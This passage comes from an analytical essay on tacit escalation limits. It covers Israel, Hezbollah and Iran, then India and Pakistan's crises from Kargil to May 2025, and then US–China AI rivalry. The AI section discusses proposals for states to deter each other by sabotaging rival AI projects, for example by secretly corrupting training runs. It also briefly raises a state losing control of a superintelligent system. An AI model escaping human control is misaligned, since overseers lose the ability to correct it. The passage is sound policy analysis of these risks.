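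The clearest recent warning was Iran's threat over Beirut. Israel bombed Dahiya despite the threat on June 7, 2026, and Iran fired at Israel for the first time since the April truce, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Israel says Iran launched missiles at it in first bombardment since ceasefire*. Israel struck back shortly after Trump said he had told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu not to, RFE/RL's *Israel Strikes Back At Iran After Trump Call To Avoid Retaliation* reported. Iran then said it was halting its attacks. Netanyahu stopped preparing another strike after more pressure from Trump, according to Politis' *Iran Concludes Military Operation Against Israel After Hours of Mutual Strikes*.

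Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), which runs to late August, lists no further exchange between Israel and Iran but several between Iran and the United States. In two of these, on June 28 and July 8, Iran replied to American strikes by attacking American forces in Kuwait and Bahrain, and the timeline records no fire at Israel. Iran may have been following a rule of retaliating only against the country that had attacked it. The rule may not last, because Trump has said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it has a new government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates* of December 4. A day later, PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) described the war as having no end in sight.

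### Shared lines or relative strength

These limits may have been focal points that both sides recognized, or they may simply have reflected what each side could do to the other. Strength alone does not explain why Israel responded differently to the rockets of August 1994 than to others, since Hezbollah was no stronger that week. The apologies, the complaints and the staged casualties of 2019 also make sense only if both sides had the same rules in mind.

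Focal points explain well where the limits lay, but they cannot explain why the limits collapsed when they did. "Tel Aviv for Dahiya" was as clear in September 2024 as it had been in 2010. By then, Israel had changed its view of Hezbollah's power to enforce the rule and perhaps, after October 7, had become more willing to take risks. The ceasefire of November 2024 formally bound both sides but mainly restrained Hezbollah, the weaker side. The balance of power therefore better explains how long the limits lasted.

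American mediation and pressure also produced much of the restraint that the theory attributes to tacit understanding. American mediators carried the messages in 1993 and wrote the text in 1996, and American presidents pressed Israel to narrow or stop its attacks in October 2024, June 2025 and June 2026. Schelling's mediator could only suggest an outcome and leave, but the United States also supplies Israel with weapons and helps shoot down Iran's missiles, so its suggestions carry more weight. Limits that depend on an American president's attention may be weak evidence of how enemies behave when they have no such patron that both can reach.

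Schelling feared that adversaries who broke one limit might not find another in time. In the short run, Israel, Hezbollah and Iran often did find one. The exchanges of April 2024, August 2024 and June 2026 all stopped quickly after a limit was broken. Over a longer period, his fear looks better founded. Iran and Israel avoided open attacks on each other's territory for 45 years after the Iranian revolution, then had five rounds of them in 26 months. The war in Gaza and the weakening of Iran's allies could have caused much of this change even if breaking the first limit had made no difference.

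Crossing one limit can lead to crossing others by revealing how the enemy reacts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Israeli planners initially saw a 60% chance that Hezbollah was resolute. A resolute Hezbollah would have a 90% chance of answering a strike on Dahiya by hitting Tel Aviv, and a cautious one a 10% chance. If Hezbollah did not hit Tel Aviv after one strike, the chance that it was resolute would fall to 14%, and if it did not after a second, to about 2%. Israel may have learned something like this from the strikes of January and July 2024.

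In Schelling's account, by contrast, a broken limit makes both sides doubt that any limit remains, so both should show less restraint. In Lebanon, Israel escalated first and much further than Hezbollah, which fits the idea that Israel had discovered that Hezbollah was weak, although Hezbollah may also have lost the means to respond. Israel and Iran both widened their range of targets from one round to the next, as Schelling would have expected.

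Israel, which most governments believe has nuclear weapons, kept to the most conspicuous limit by not using them in any round, even when hundreds of ballistic missiles were falling on its cities and bases. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these wars did not test whether that limit would hold between two nuclear-armed enemies.

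## Escalation thresholds between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and have had six military crises since. Their main dispute is over Kashmir, which both claim and each partly holds. The Line of Control that divides it began as a ceasefire line, and in the Simla Agreement of 1972 both governments promised to respect it. Farther south they share an international border that they mostly accept. India claims the land just beyond the Line of Control, but an attack across the international border is plainly an attack on another country. An escalating war would therefore have two conspicuous thresholds, first the Line of Control and then the international border.

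### Kargil

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control near Kargil and occupied heights overlooking the road that supplies Indian forces in Ladakh. Pakistan said they were Kashmiri militants. India counterattacked uphill and in late May sent in its air force, with orders not to cross the line. The former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood explains in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) that the government did not want anyone to see the use of air power as escalation. The air chief, A. Y. Tipnis, twice asked Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee for permission to cross. Vajpayee refused both times, the second time "in a voice firmer than I have ever heard", as Tipnis recalled in The Weekend Leader's *Vajpayee was firm on not crossing LoC during Kargil*.

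The order made the fighting harder for India. Pilots had to attack from awkward directions and could not bomb the camps across the line that supplied the intruders. Tipnis thought they would have done better with more freedom. India lost two jets and a helicopter in the first days, and its infantry had to take the heights by assault. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War at the Top of the World* reports more than 1,000 killed and wounded on each side in 74 days, though nobody can say how many of those casualties resulted from the order.

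Pakistan's air force was also careful. Its F-16s stayed 10 to 20 miles back on their own side of the line, according to The EurAsian Times' *When Eagles Kept Falcons At Bay*. Pakistan did shoot down two Indian jets, but said they had crossed the line first. India's restraint impressed other governments. The G8 called on Pakistan to respect the line, and even China, Pakistan's ally, advised a return to the earlier positions. When Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif flew to Washington in July, President Clinton told him to withdraw. India may therefore have kept to the line as much to win American support as to reach an understanding with Pakistan.

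### Two crises without a strike

In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and mobilized about 800,000 troops. Yusuf and Zeb (2026) report in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* that India planned a commando raid across the Line of Control in January 2002 but called it off. India's reserve formations took more than a month to deploy, and by then Pakistan was ready. A second attack, on an army camp in May, brought the two sides close to war again. Brajesh Mishra, Prime Minister Vajpayee's security adviser, later said that crossing either the line or the Punjab border would certainly have meant all-out war. By the time India withdrew in October, the mobilization had cost about $1.5 billion and caused 798 casualties without a battle.

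Indian strategists then discussed a plan called Cold Start, under which smaller forces would attack quickly and stop a short way into Pakistan. This limit was a matter of degree. Pakistan responded by developing the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a 70-kilometer range, for use against such an attack. India has said it never adopted the plan.

India also held back after ten gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 174 people in Mumbai in November 2008. In December, Indian jets flew two to four kilometers into Pakistani airspace. India called this inadvertent, and Pakistan publicly accepted the explanation, much as the Soviet Union had let the attack near Vladivostok pass in 1950.

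### Crossing the line, 2016 and 2019

In September 2016, after militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri, India announced that it had carried out a raid across the Line of Control. It said special forces had hit several targets on the Pakistani side. Pakistan denied that anything had happened and took foreign diplomats to the site. Yusuf, who later became Pakistan's national security adviser, and Zeb note that both armies had long made small raids across the line, but India had never publicly taken credit for one before. The denial let Pakistan avoid public pressure to retaliate, but Yusuf and Zeb think it may also have encouraged India to believe it could do more.

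In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama. Twelve days later Indian aircraft crossed the Line of Control and bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. India described the target as non-military. Pakistan responded the next day by bombing near Indian military positions in Kashmir. It then shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot, whom it soon released. The bombings were the first air attacks by either country on the other's territory since their 1971 war.

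Afterwards, the Indian government spoke of a "new normal" and the Pakistani government of "quid pro quo plus". An enemy can easily predict a reply in kind, but Pakistani officials left the "plus" ambiguous (Carnegie Endowment, 2020).

### Four days in May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, a 1960 agreement that divides the region's rivers and had stayed in force through every war since. Pakistan denied involvement and said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

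Shortly after 1 a.m. on May 7, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Five were in Pakistani-administered Kashmir and four in Pakistani Punjab, which the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* calls the heartland of Pakistan's army. India had not struck so deep in Punjab since 1971 and had never used cruise missiles against Pakistan. It crossed these thresholds but emphasized that it had observed another limit by hitting no military targets. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) suggests that this restraint may have led to the loss of Indian aircraft. Attacking Pakistan's air defenses first would have protected Indian pilots but killed Pakistani soldiers. Pakistan apparently shot down several jets over India within hours.

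The fighting could have ended there, after India had punished Pakistan and Pakistan had hurt India in return. But that night, according to India, Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles. On the morning of May 8, Indian drones attacked air-defense radars, including one in Lahore, and India said it had responded "in the same domain, with the same intensity". An enemy could recognize this limit, but Pakistan's military denied launching the earlier attack, so the Pakistani public saw only new aggression. Even Pakistanis who believed India could object that Lahore and Karachi, their two largest cities, were not equivalent to the smaller cities India said Pakistan had attacked.

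Drones were a new category of weapon for both countries. They let each side reach deep into the other's territory without risking a pilot. The wargames with drones suggest that losing a pilot provokes a stronger response than losing a drone. Drone attacks were also easier to deny, since there was no pilot to capture. But no particular number of drones stood out as too many. The exchange continued the next night, and India's head of air operations later said that "relentless attacks" by drones had persuaded India's leaders to strike where it would hurt.

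That strike came in the early hours of May 10, when India hit at least 11 military sites, most of them air bases. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time, along with larger drones. It is unclear which side struck first that night. Indian defenses seem to have intercepted a Pakistani missile near Sirsa shortly after midnight, about two hours before the explosions at Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad. However, Pakistan's foreign minister told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that the attack on Nur Khan had left his country no option but to retaliate.

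There is no evidence that a crewed aircraft entered the other country's airspace on any of the four days, although both sides had many in the air. This may not have been a tacit limit. The Stimson Center attributes it to fear of the other side's air defenses, and cruise missiles and drones had also made crossing less necessary. Other restraints are harder to explain this way. Ground forces fought across the Line of Control but did not try to seize posts, and south of Kashmir they apparently did not fire at all. The navies maneuvered without fighting.

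The governments disagree about much of what happened:

| Question | India's account | Pakistan's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was behind Pahalgam? | Groups that Pakistan supports | Not Pakistan; perhaps India itself | Little is public, though most governments accepted India's view |
| Who died on May 7? | Over 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | Pakistan had warning and reportedly cleared likely targets |
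| How many Indian jets were lost? | Some, it later admitted, but not six | Six | Signs of up to four |
| Did Pakistan send drones before the last night? | Yes, hundreds | No | Videos show Indian air defenses firing on both nights |
| What did Pakistan hit on May 10? | Limited damage at four sites | Major damage at 15 air bases | Satellite images show almost none |
| Who arranged the ceasefire? | The two armies, directly | The United States helped | Both channels were in use |

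### Nuclear signals and the ceasefire

Neither government made many open nuclear threats. On May 8 Vice President JD Vance called the war "none of our business". The next day, after intelligence that CNN described as alarming, he phoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. He made the call hours before the Nur Khan strike, although some reports trace American fears to that strike.

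In May 2025, India struck the Nur Khan air base, just over a mile from the headquarters that runs Pakistan's nuclear planning. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, who disagreed about what the strike meant. A former Indian officer said its location was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Other former officers said India had not meant to strike a nuclear facility. In Pakistan, the strike could look like preparation to destroy the nuclear command. India denied a rumor that it had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, and there is little evidence that it did.

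At 7:30 a.m. on May 10, Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defense minister said no meeting was scheduled. In between, or shortly before, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and apparently obtained his agreement to a ceasefire. Rubio also called India's foreign minister, who reportedly insisted that any offer come through the hotline between the two armies. Pakistan's director of military operations had been trying that line since 9:15 a.m., Indian time. He reached his counterpart at 1:15 p.m., and at 3:30 they agreed to stop all firing on land, in the air and at sea from 5 p.m. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did.

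The ceasefire terms were as simple as "no gas". To agree to fire only at certain targets, or to send fewer drones, the two officers would have had to settle who had broken which limit first. The American calls helped both sides stop at the same time, since neither could safely stop alone.

### Which thresholds have gone

India and Pakistan crossed most of these thresholds in their wars of 1965 and 1971, so the table includes only dates since the nuclear tests of 1998.

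| Type | Threshold | First crossed | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Troops seize ground across the Line of Control | 1999 | Pakistan |
| People | Openly announced ground raid across the line | 2016 | India; Pakistan denies it |
| Machines | Crewed aircraft cross the line to attack | 2019 | India |
| Place | Strike on Pakistan outside Kashmir | 2019 | India |
| Place | Strikes on Punjab | May 7, 2025 | India |
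| Weapon | Cruise missiles | May 7, 2025 | India |
| Weapon | Armed drones on a large scale | May 7–8, 2025 | Both; Pakistan denied it at the time |
| Target | Air defenses deep inside the country | May 8, 2025 | India, which said it was replying to attacks on its own bases |
| Target | Air bases hit with missiles | May 10, 2025 | Both; order disputed |
| Weapon | Conventional ballistic missiles | May 9–10, 2025 | Pakistan |
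| People | Ground forces cross the international border | Not crossed | |
| Target | Nuclear sites | Not crossed | |
| Weapon | Nuclear weapons | Not crossed | |

India and Pakistan have explicitly agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They exchange lists of these facilities every January 1, and did so even in 2002, when their armies were facing each other.

### A rising floor or new places to stop

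One of McClafferty's interviewees said that the next confrontation "will not start from zero", but from where the last one ended on May 10. On this view, voters will accept no less than what their government did last time, so each crisis leaves fewer limits for the next. Modi's statements support this view. On May 12, 2025, he announced that India would answer terrorist attacks on its own terms, would not tolerate nuclear blackmail and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. That last rule would remove the limit India had stressed on May 7, when it spared Pakistan's armed forces. Bisaria, in *New doctrines, old dangers*, describes the result as a credible doctrine of controlled escalation. Najam (2026) replies from Pakistan that there is no new strategic normal, only a cycle in which "escalation substitutes for strategy".

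The opposing view is that the two sides keep finding new limits. The Wire argues that both recognized in 2025 that they had room to punish each other with conventional weapons and did not need nuclear signals. India limited itself first to militant sites, then to air defenses, then to attacks from a distance on military targets, and each limit differed in kind from the one before.

These improvised limits were short-lived, however. India spared military targets for a little over a day, and its restriction to air defenses lasted less than two days. By contrast, neither country bombed the other's territory from the air in the 47 years before 2019. Old limits had time to become habits, but in May 2025 each side had only hours to notice a new limit and decide whether to trust it. The last limit may have held only because the fighting stopped the same day.

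The case for a rising floor also has weaknesses. India's responses grew in 2016, 2019 and 2025, but three events of different sizes would fall in ascending order by chance one time in six. The first crisis, Kargil, was also the deadliest, killing many hundreds of people, while the 2025 conflict killed fewer than 200. A list of Indian strikes also leaves out the attacks after which India did not strike. In November 2025 a car bomb near Delhi's Red Fort killed more than ten people, and despite Modi's doctrine India did not attack Pakistan. The floor applies only if India decides to retaliate, and India still seems free not to.

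On balance, the evidence suggests that the floor is rising for both the places struck and the weapons used. Pakistan would now find it hard to treat a strike on Punjab as unthinkable, and India would find it hard to see a ballistic missile that way. Both countries are also preparing for larger exchanges. A survey of expert opinion in Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn* (2026) concluded that the 2025 conflict may have lowered the threshold for the next one.

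The Line of Control has recovered some of its force. Although missiles flew over it in 2025, it can evidently still limit where soldiers go. Al Majalla's *Are India and Pakistan heading for renewed war?* found almost no diplomatic contact a year after the conflict, with trade and the water treaty still suspended, yet the ceasefire has mostly lasted. In July 2026 the two sides exchanged small-arms fire in Rajouri, which Vesti.ru, citing the Indian channel NDTV, called the first major violation since May 2025. Recent incidents have been minor. IANS's *Army opens fire after suspicious movement along LoC in J&K's Poonch* (2026) reported that Indian soldiers fired at suspicious movement on November 16, and Hindustan Times' *Pakistani intruder arrested along LoC in J-K's Poonch* (2026) reported the arrest later that month of a man who had crossed the line there.

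### Why Pakistan's nuclear thresholds are vague

In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw Pakistan's nuclear weapons, told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan would use them if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy or destabilized it from within. He gave no figures for these thresholds. Yusuf and Zeb think he meant to reassure foreign governments, since all four circumstances are extreme. Pakistan's later development of the short-range Nasr missile suggested that it might use nuclear weapons much earlier in a war.

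Pakistan has good reasons to be vague about its thresholds. It has the weaker conventional forces and wants to deter any large attack, so it does not want to tell India how much it would tolerate. Pakistan would also damage its reputation if it set a precise threshold and did nothing when India crossed it. Uncertainty also worries Washington, which Pakistan counts on to restrain India.

An example with invented numbers shows an advantage and a drawback of a vague threshold. Suppose Pakistan announces that it will use nuclear weapons if Indian troops advance 50 kilometers, and India believes it. India can then safely advance 49. Suppose instead that India knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number of kilometers from 1 to 100. The first kilometer carries a 1 in 100 risk. If nothing has happened after 10 kilometers, the next carries a risk of 1 in 90, and after 40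 the risk is 1 in 60. A government that refuses a risk of 1 in 90 will stop at 10 kilometers, and one that refuses 1 in 60 will stop at 40. Both stop sooner than they would if the threshold were announced. But Pakistan does not know which government it faces, so when Indian troops are 9 kilometers in, it cannot tell whether they are about to stop and might act first out of fear that they will continue.

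The vagueness of Pakistan's nuclear thresholds strengthens deterrence before a war but makes it harder for expectations to converge during one. This difficulty is smallest where another conspicuous line is available, such as the border. India cannot know how much territory counts as "a large part", but it can be sure that taking none would not cross the threshold, and in 2025 it kept its ground forces on its own side. The other thresholds have no such line. After striking 11 military sites, India could not know whether striking a twelfth or a thirtieth would count as destroying a large part of Pakistan's air force. Pakistan had warned in 2002 that scrapping the Indus Waters Treaty would amount to economic strangulation, but India's suspension of the treaty in 2025 did not immediately stop the rivers, and nobody has said how much water India would have to withhold to cross the threshold.

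Pakistan has since tried to distinguish its conventional missiles more clearly from its nuclear forces by creating an Army Rocket Force Command for them, with its own personnel, weapons and chain of command. War on the Rocks describes this as a way to control escalation with conventional firepower. The separation could help India recognize a conventional attack as conventional, but only if Indian officers believe it is real during the few minutes that a missile is in the air.

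## AI capabilities that rise by degrees and the missing threshold

Most of the thresholds India and Pakistan crossed were events both could see, such as the first missile to hit an air base. The United States and China, the leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), are competing over capabilities that are much harder to divide into steps. Each may fear that the other will gain a decisive military advantage from AI, and some strategists expect this fear to lead to sabotage or war. To hold back without a treaty, the two would need a capability threshold, a point in AI's development at which each expects the other to stop or to act. Such a threshold could depend on what a system can do, or on a proxy such as the amount of computation used to train it.

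### Smooth scales and sudden scores

Whether AI seems to advance gradually depends partly on how people measure it. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since 2024. In November Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, against a previous high of 169. That was faster than the trend, but five points is only about four months of progress at the usual rate.

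The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. The date when models pass a seemingly natural limit, such as a working day or a working week, depends on the success rate required. Models would pass each limit later if METR required 80% success, so two governments with different standards could disagree about whether a particular model had passed it.

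Scores on a single test can change much more suddenly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%. So observers could still disagree about whether a model had mastered the test and which model was ahead.

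The same progress can look sudden on individual tests and smooth on an overall scale. Suppose that models master 24 tests one after another over two years, going from 0% to 100% on each in a single month. Scores on each test jump suddenly, but the average across all 24 rises steadily by about four percentage points a month.

AI therefore produces many events that look discrete, but governments have not agreed that any one of them matters most. In the model with twenty stopping places, the players had only a 9% chance of choosing the same place when five were equally prominent. A perfect score on a reasoning test also gives a state no new weapon, so a rival has little reason to treat it as the start of the danger.

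### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival states could restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They were concerned with superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state would be in danger whether a rival controlled such a system or lost control of it. They therefore expected states to disable a threatening project before it was finished, by methods ranging from secretly corrupting a model's training to bombing data centers.

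They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explained that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on acting first.

The proposal is a case of tacit bargaining. According to the proposal, the threat could stabilize the competition without lengthy treaty negotiations, as long as states recognized their shared situation. But under the same proposal, a state should expect to lose its project if *any* rival considers the risk unacceptable. Each rival therefore has its own threshold for acting, which the others have to guess.

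Their most specific trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and so build their successors. According to *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an appendix to the proposal also lists highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as critical capabilities. When a Lawfare interviewer suggested that superhuman ability in one such field would be enough to trigger sabotage, Hendrycks answered that it would depend.

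### Whether sabotage needs a clear trigger

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney objected that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A country that advances in small steps may never give its rival a clear occasion to respond. Abecassis made the objection more precise by listing three requirements for a red line: the dangerous outcome must be impossible without crossing it, the rival must be able to monitor it, and both sides must be able to state it clearly.

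He argued that automated research meets these conditions poorly. AI systems already help researchers, and they will speed up research by gradually increasing amounts. By the time the work is fully automated, a rival may have little time to react. A line drawn earlier would be hard to confine to dangerous projects, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too. Inspections would make monitoring easier, and Hendrycks and his coauthors hoped to obtain them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis pointed out that this is circular, since the threat depends on a line that nobody can monitor without the inspections.

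In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagined American analysts watching China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly concluding that it was racing toward superintelligence. They could also miss a better algorithm that needed few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Arnold called for clear thresholds for action but did not identify any. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also left the question of which activities could serve as a red line to further research.

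Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help would clearly justify sabotage, and that most projections give rivals months or years to notice it. They also denied that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. They accepted that a trigger as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) would not work.

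The power grid is a weaker precedent for AI than it appears. A government unsure how large a cyberattack the United States would tolerate can stay safe by not attacking at all. AI developers have no equivalent option, because they are already building more capable systems and would have to choose where to stop. A vague threshold may make them more cautious, but they can't use it to determine which advance would go too far.

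Hendrycks and Khoja's last answer was that early, mild sabotage could show a rival that it had crossed a line. They also argued that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. Each claim is plausible, but a single attack may not be able to both mark a line and deter anonymously. If engineers take a corrupted training run for an ordinary fault, the attack slows the project without sending a message. Even if they recognize the sabotage, they may not know whether it was a response to the model's size, its skill at hacking or its use in research. North Vietnam had the same difficulty interpreting American bombing.

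*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, later reviewed both sides of the debate and agreed that ambiguity can deter. NATO has not defined exactly when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft in its airspace, but Russia would probably send more if it knew they were safe. Delaney gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage. If both happened, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

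### Ten to the twenty-fifth or twenty-sixth

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the most obvious candidate for a numerical line. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models above 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure in a law later that year.

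Both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are powers of ten, like most of the sums that people named in Schelling's money problem. A preference for powers of ten rules out 3.7 × 10²⁵, but it does not help anyone choose between the two. An online essay, *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, calls the exponent a "free variable" and argues that a compute limit cannot be a focal point until its number has become focal.

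A fixed compute limit also restricts capability less as training methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability. After two years, a training run just under 10²⁵ operations would produce a model as capable as one that once needed nearly 9 × 10²⁵, which is close to the higher threshold. A country could obey the limit and still build the models the limit was meant to prevent. Regulators could lower the number every year, but they would then lose the advantage of a familiar figure.

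Arms control offers a discouraging precedent for agreeing on such a number. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from seismology. The two governments never settled the difference, and the treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

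Schelling's theory would predict that outcome, since the negotiators failed to agree on a quantity and then agreed on a difference in kind. But they also disagreed about inspection procedures, and only underground tests required inspections, so the numbers may not have been the main obstacle.

Daley suggests that the United States and China could agree to declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold. Because crossing the threshold would call for a declaration rather than an attack, it would not have to mark the point where AI becomes dangerous, and a badly chosen number would do much less harm. The two governments would still have to decide how much to reveal, since the records that prove compliance could also expose secrets.

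### Company thresholds and automated research

AI companies have written their own capability thresholds. Anthropic, for instance, distinguishes between models that could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons and models that could help create new ones. This is a difference of kind, but deciding which side of it a model falls on takes tests and judgment. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in September 2026, and in November judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden change in advance.

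A foreign government would have to trust the company's tests as well as its word. The thresholds also depend on what competitors do. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written that they might relax their safeguards if others did. A company therefore has more reason to keep its thresholds if it expects its rivals to keep theirs, but that expectation can also break down.

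Fully automated AI research stands out more than any of these numbers because "no human involvement", like "no gas", is the end of a scale. But "no gas" is at the start of its scale, so the first gas shell fired violates the ban. Full automation comes after every degree of partial automation, and from abroad a project that was 99% automated would look much the same as one that was fully automated.

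Even the company doing the research may find its position hard to describe. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. A Chinese analyst could cite the report to argue for waiting or the interview to argue for sabotage.

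| Candidate line | Why it might stand out | Why rivals might not converge on it |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect score on a test | It is the top of the scale | There are many tests and several ways of running each |
| 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | Both are round numbers that governments have put in law | There are two of them, and better methods change what they mean |
| A company's capability threshold | The company has published it | Each company writes and judges its own |
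| Fully automated research | It leaves no human part in the work | It comes late, by degrees and out of sight |

### No moment to attack and no place to stop

Gradual progress in AI may make war less likely. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different speeds in different fields. No single step would then give one country complete dominance, and leaders who saw this would be less tempted by violence. An official who wanted to attack this month would have trouble explaining why the country shouldn't have attacked earlier or couldn't wait longer.

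Schelling's theory implies that the same lack of a threshold makes it harder to stop. Mazarr does not argue this; it is an inference from the case of the negotiator who slides from 50% to 49%. A government that paused at an index score of 180 could not easily explain why it had stopped there rather than at 181, so its rival would have little reason to expect the pause to last. Developers who know only that danger lies somewhere ahead also have a reason to take one more step, as players did in experiments where nobody knew the exact tipping point.

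Private thresholds are also dangerous because two governments that both want to avoid a fight can choose different limits. Suppose, with invented thresholds, that the leading country's best model scores 174 on the Epoch index and that its top score rises by 14 points a year. Its leaders believe their rival will resort to sabotage at 200 and plan to stop just short of that, but the rival has actually decided on 190. The sabotage will come in about 14 months, almost nine months before the leaders meant to stop. If the rival's spies also overestimate the score by five points, it will come about four months earlier still.

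Better information would correct only one of these errors. In her essay in the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, and that faster and more visible progress would reduce miscalculation. Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. Even if Kreps is right about visibility, the leaders in the example could know the exact score and still not know that their rival had chosen 190.

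The rival could announce its threshold. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that an opponent could then safely come right up to the line, which is also a reason for Pakistan to keep its nuclear thresholds vague. But that opponent would still have stopped, so an announced line would work if it left enough margin before the real danger.

Some evidence from tabletop games fits the idea that rivals carry on when there is no clear line. Abecassis reports that teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The sabotage slowed both projects, but he had not seen a game in which it stopped development. He acknowledges that the sample is small. Weak sabotage could also explain the result as well as the lack of a clear line does.

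China may also have no threshold for attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. If so, sabotage would only delay the technology they planned to copy.

### How a line could still emerge

Mazarr accepts that his argument would change if one profound threshold appeared that made a country fear strategic defeat. Delaney thinks a large algorithmic breakthrough could cause a sudden jump in capabilities, though it would surprise him after years of fairly steady progress. To serve as a focal point, a jump would have to be demonstrated publicly, so that each government knew the other had seen it too. If an American laboratory made the breakthrough in secret, Chinese leaders could not base any expectations on it.

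A sudden jump in AI capabilities would provide an obvious place to stop and an obvious moment to attack, and it is hard to say which would matter more. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged preventive war unlikely overall, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The greater danger of attack might therefore come from the country that had made the jump.

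Governments could also create a line by agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capability until development could continue safely. The threshold in a treaty would not have to stand out beforehand. Everyone in Schelling's small sample accepted the mediator's suggested split of $11 and $5, which few of them would have thought of alone. Abecassis's essay recommends drawing the line early, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can observe more easily. Such a line would apply more to states' actions than to their systems' capabilities.

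Any such number would favor one country over the other, since the leading country would prefer a threshold that its next model wouldn't reach, and the country behind would prefer one that its rival was about to reach. In the experiments, even small conflicts of interest like this made agreement much harder. Daley adds that a leading country that expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept any monitoring, so the two are most likely to agree on a line while neither is sure that its lead would last.

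## Limits on what AI rivals do

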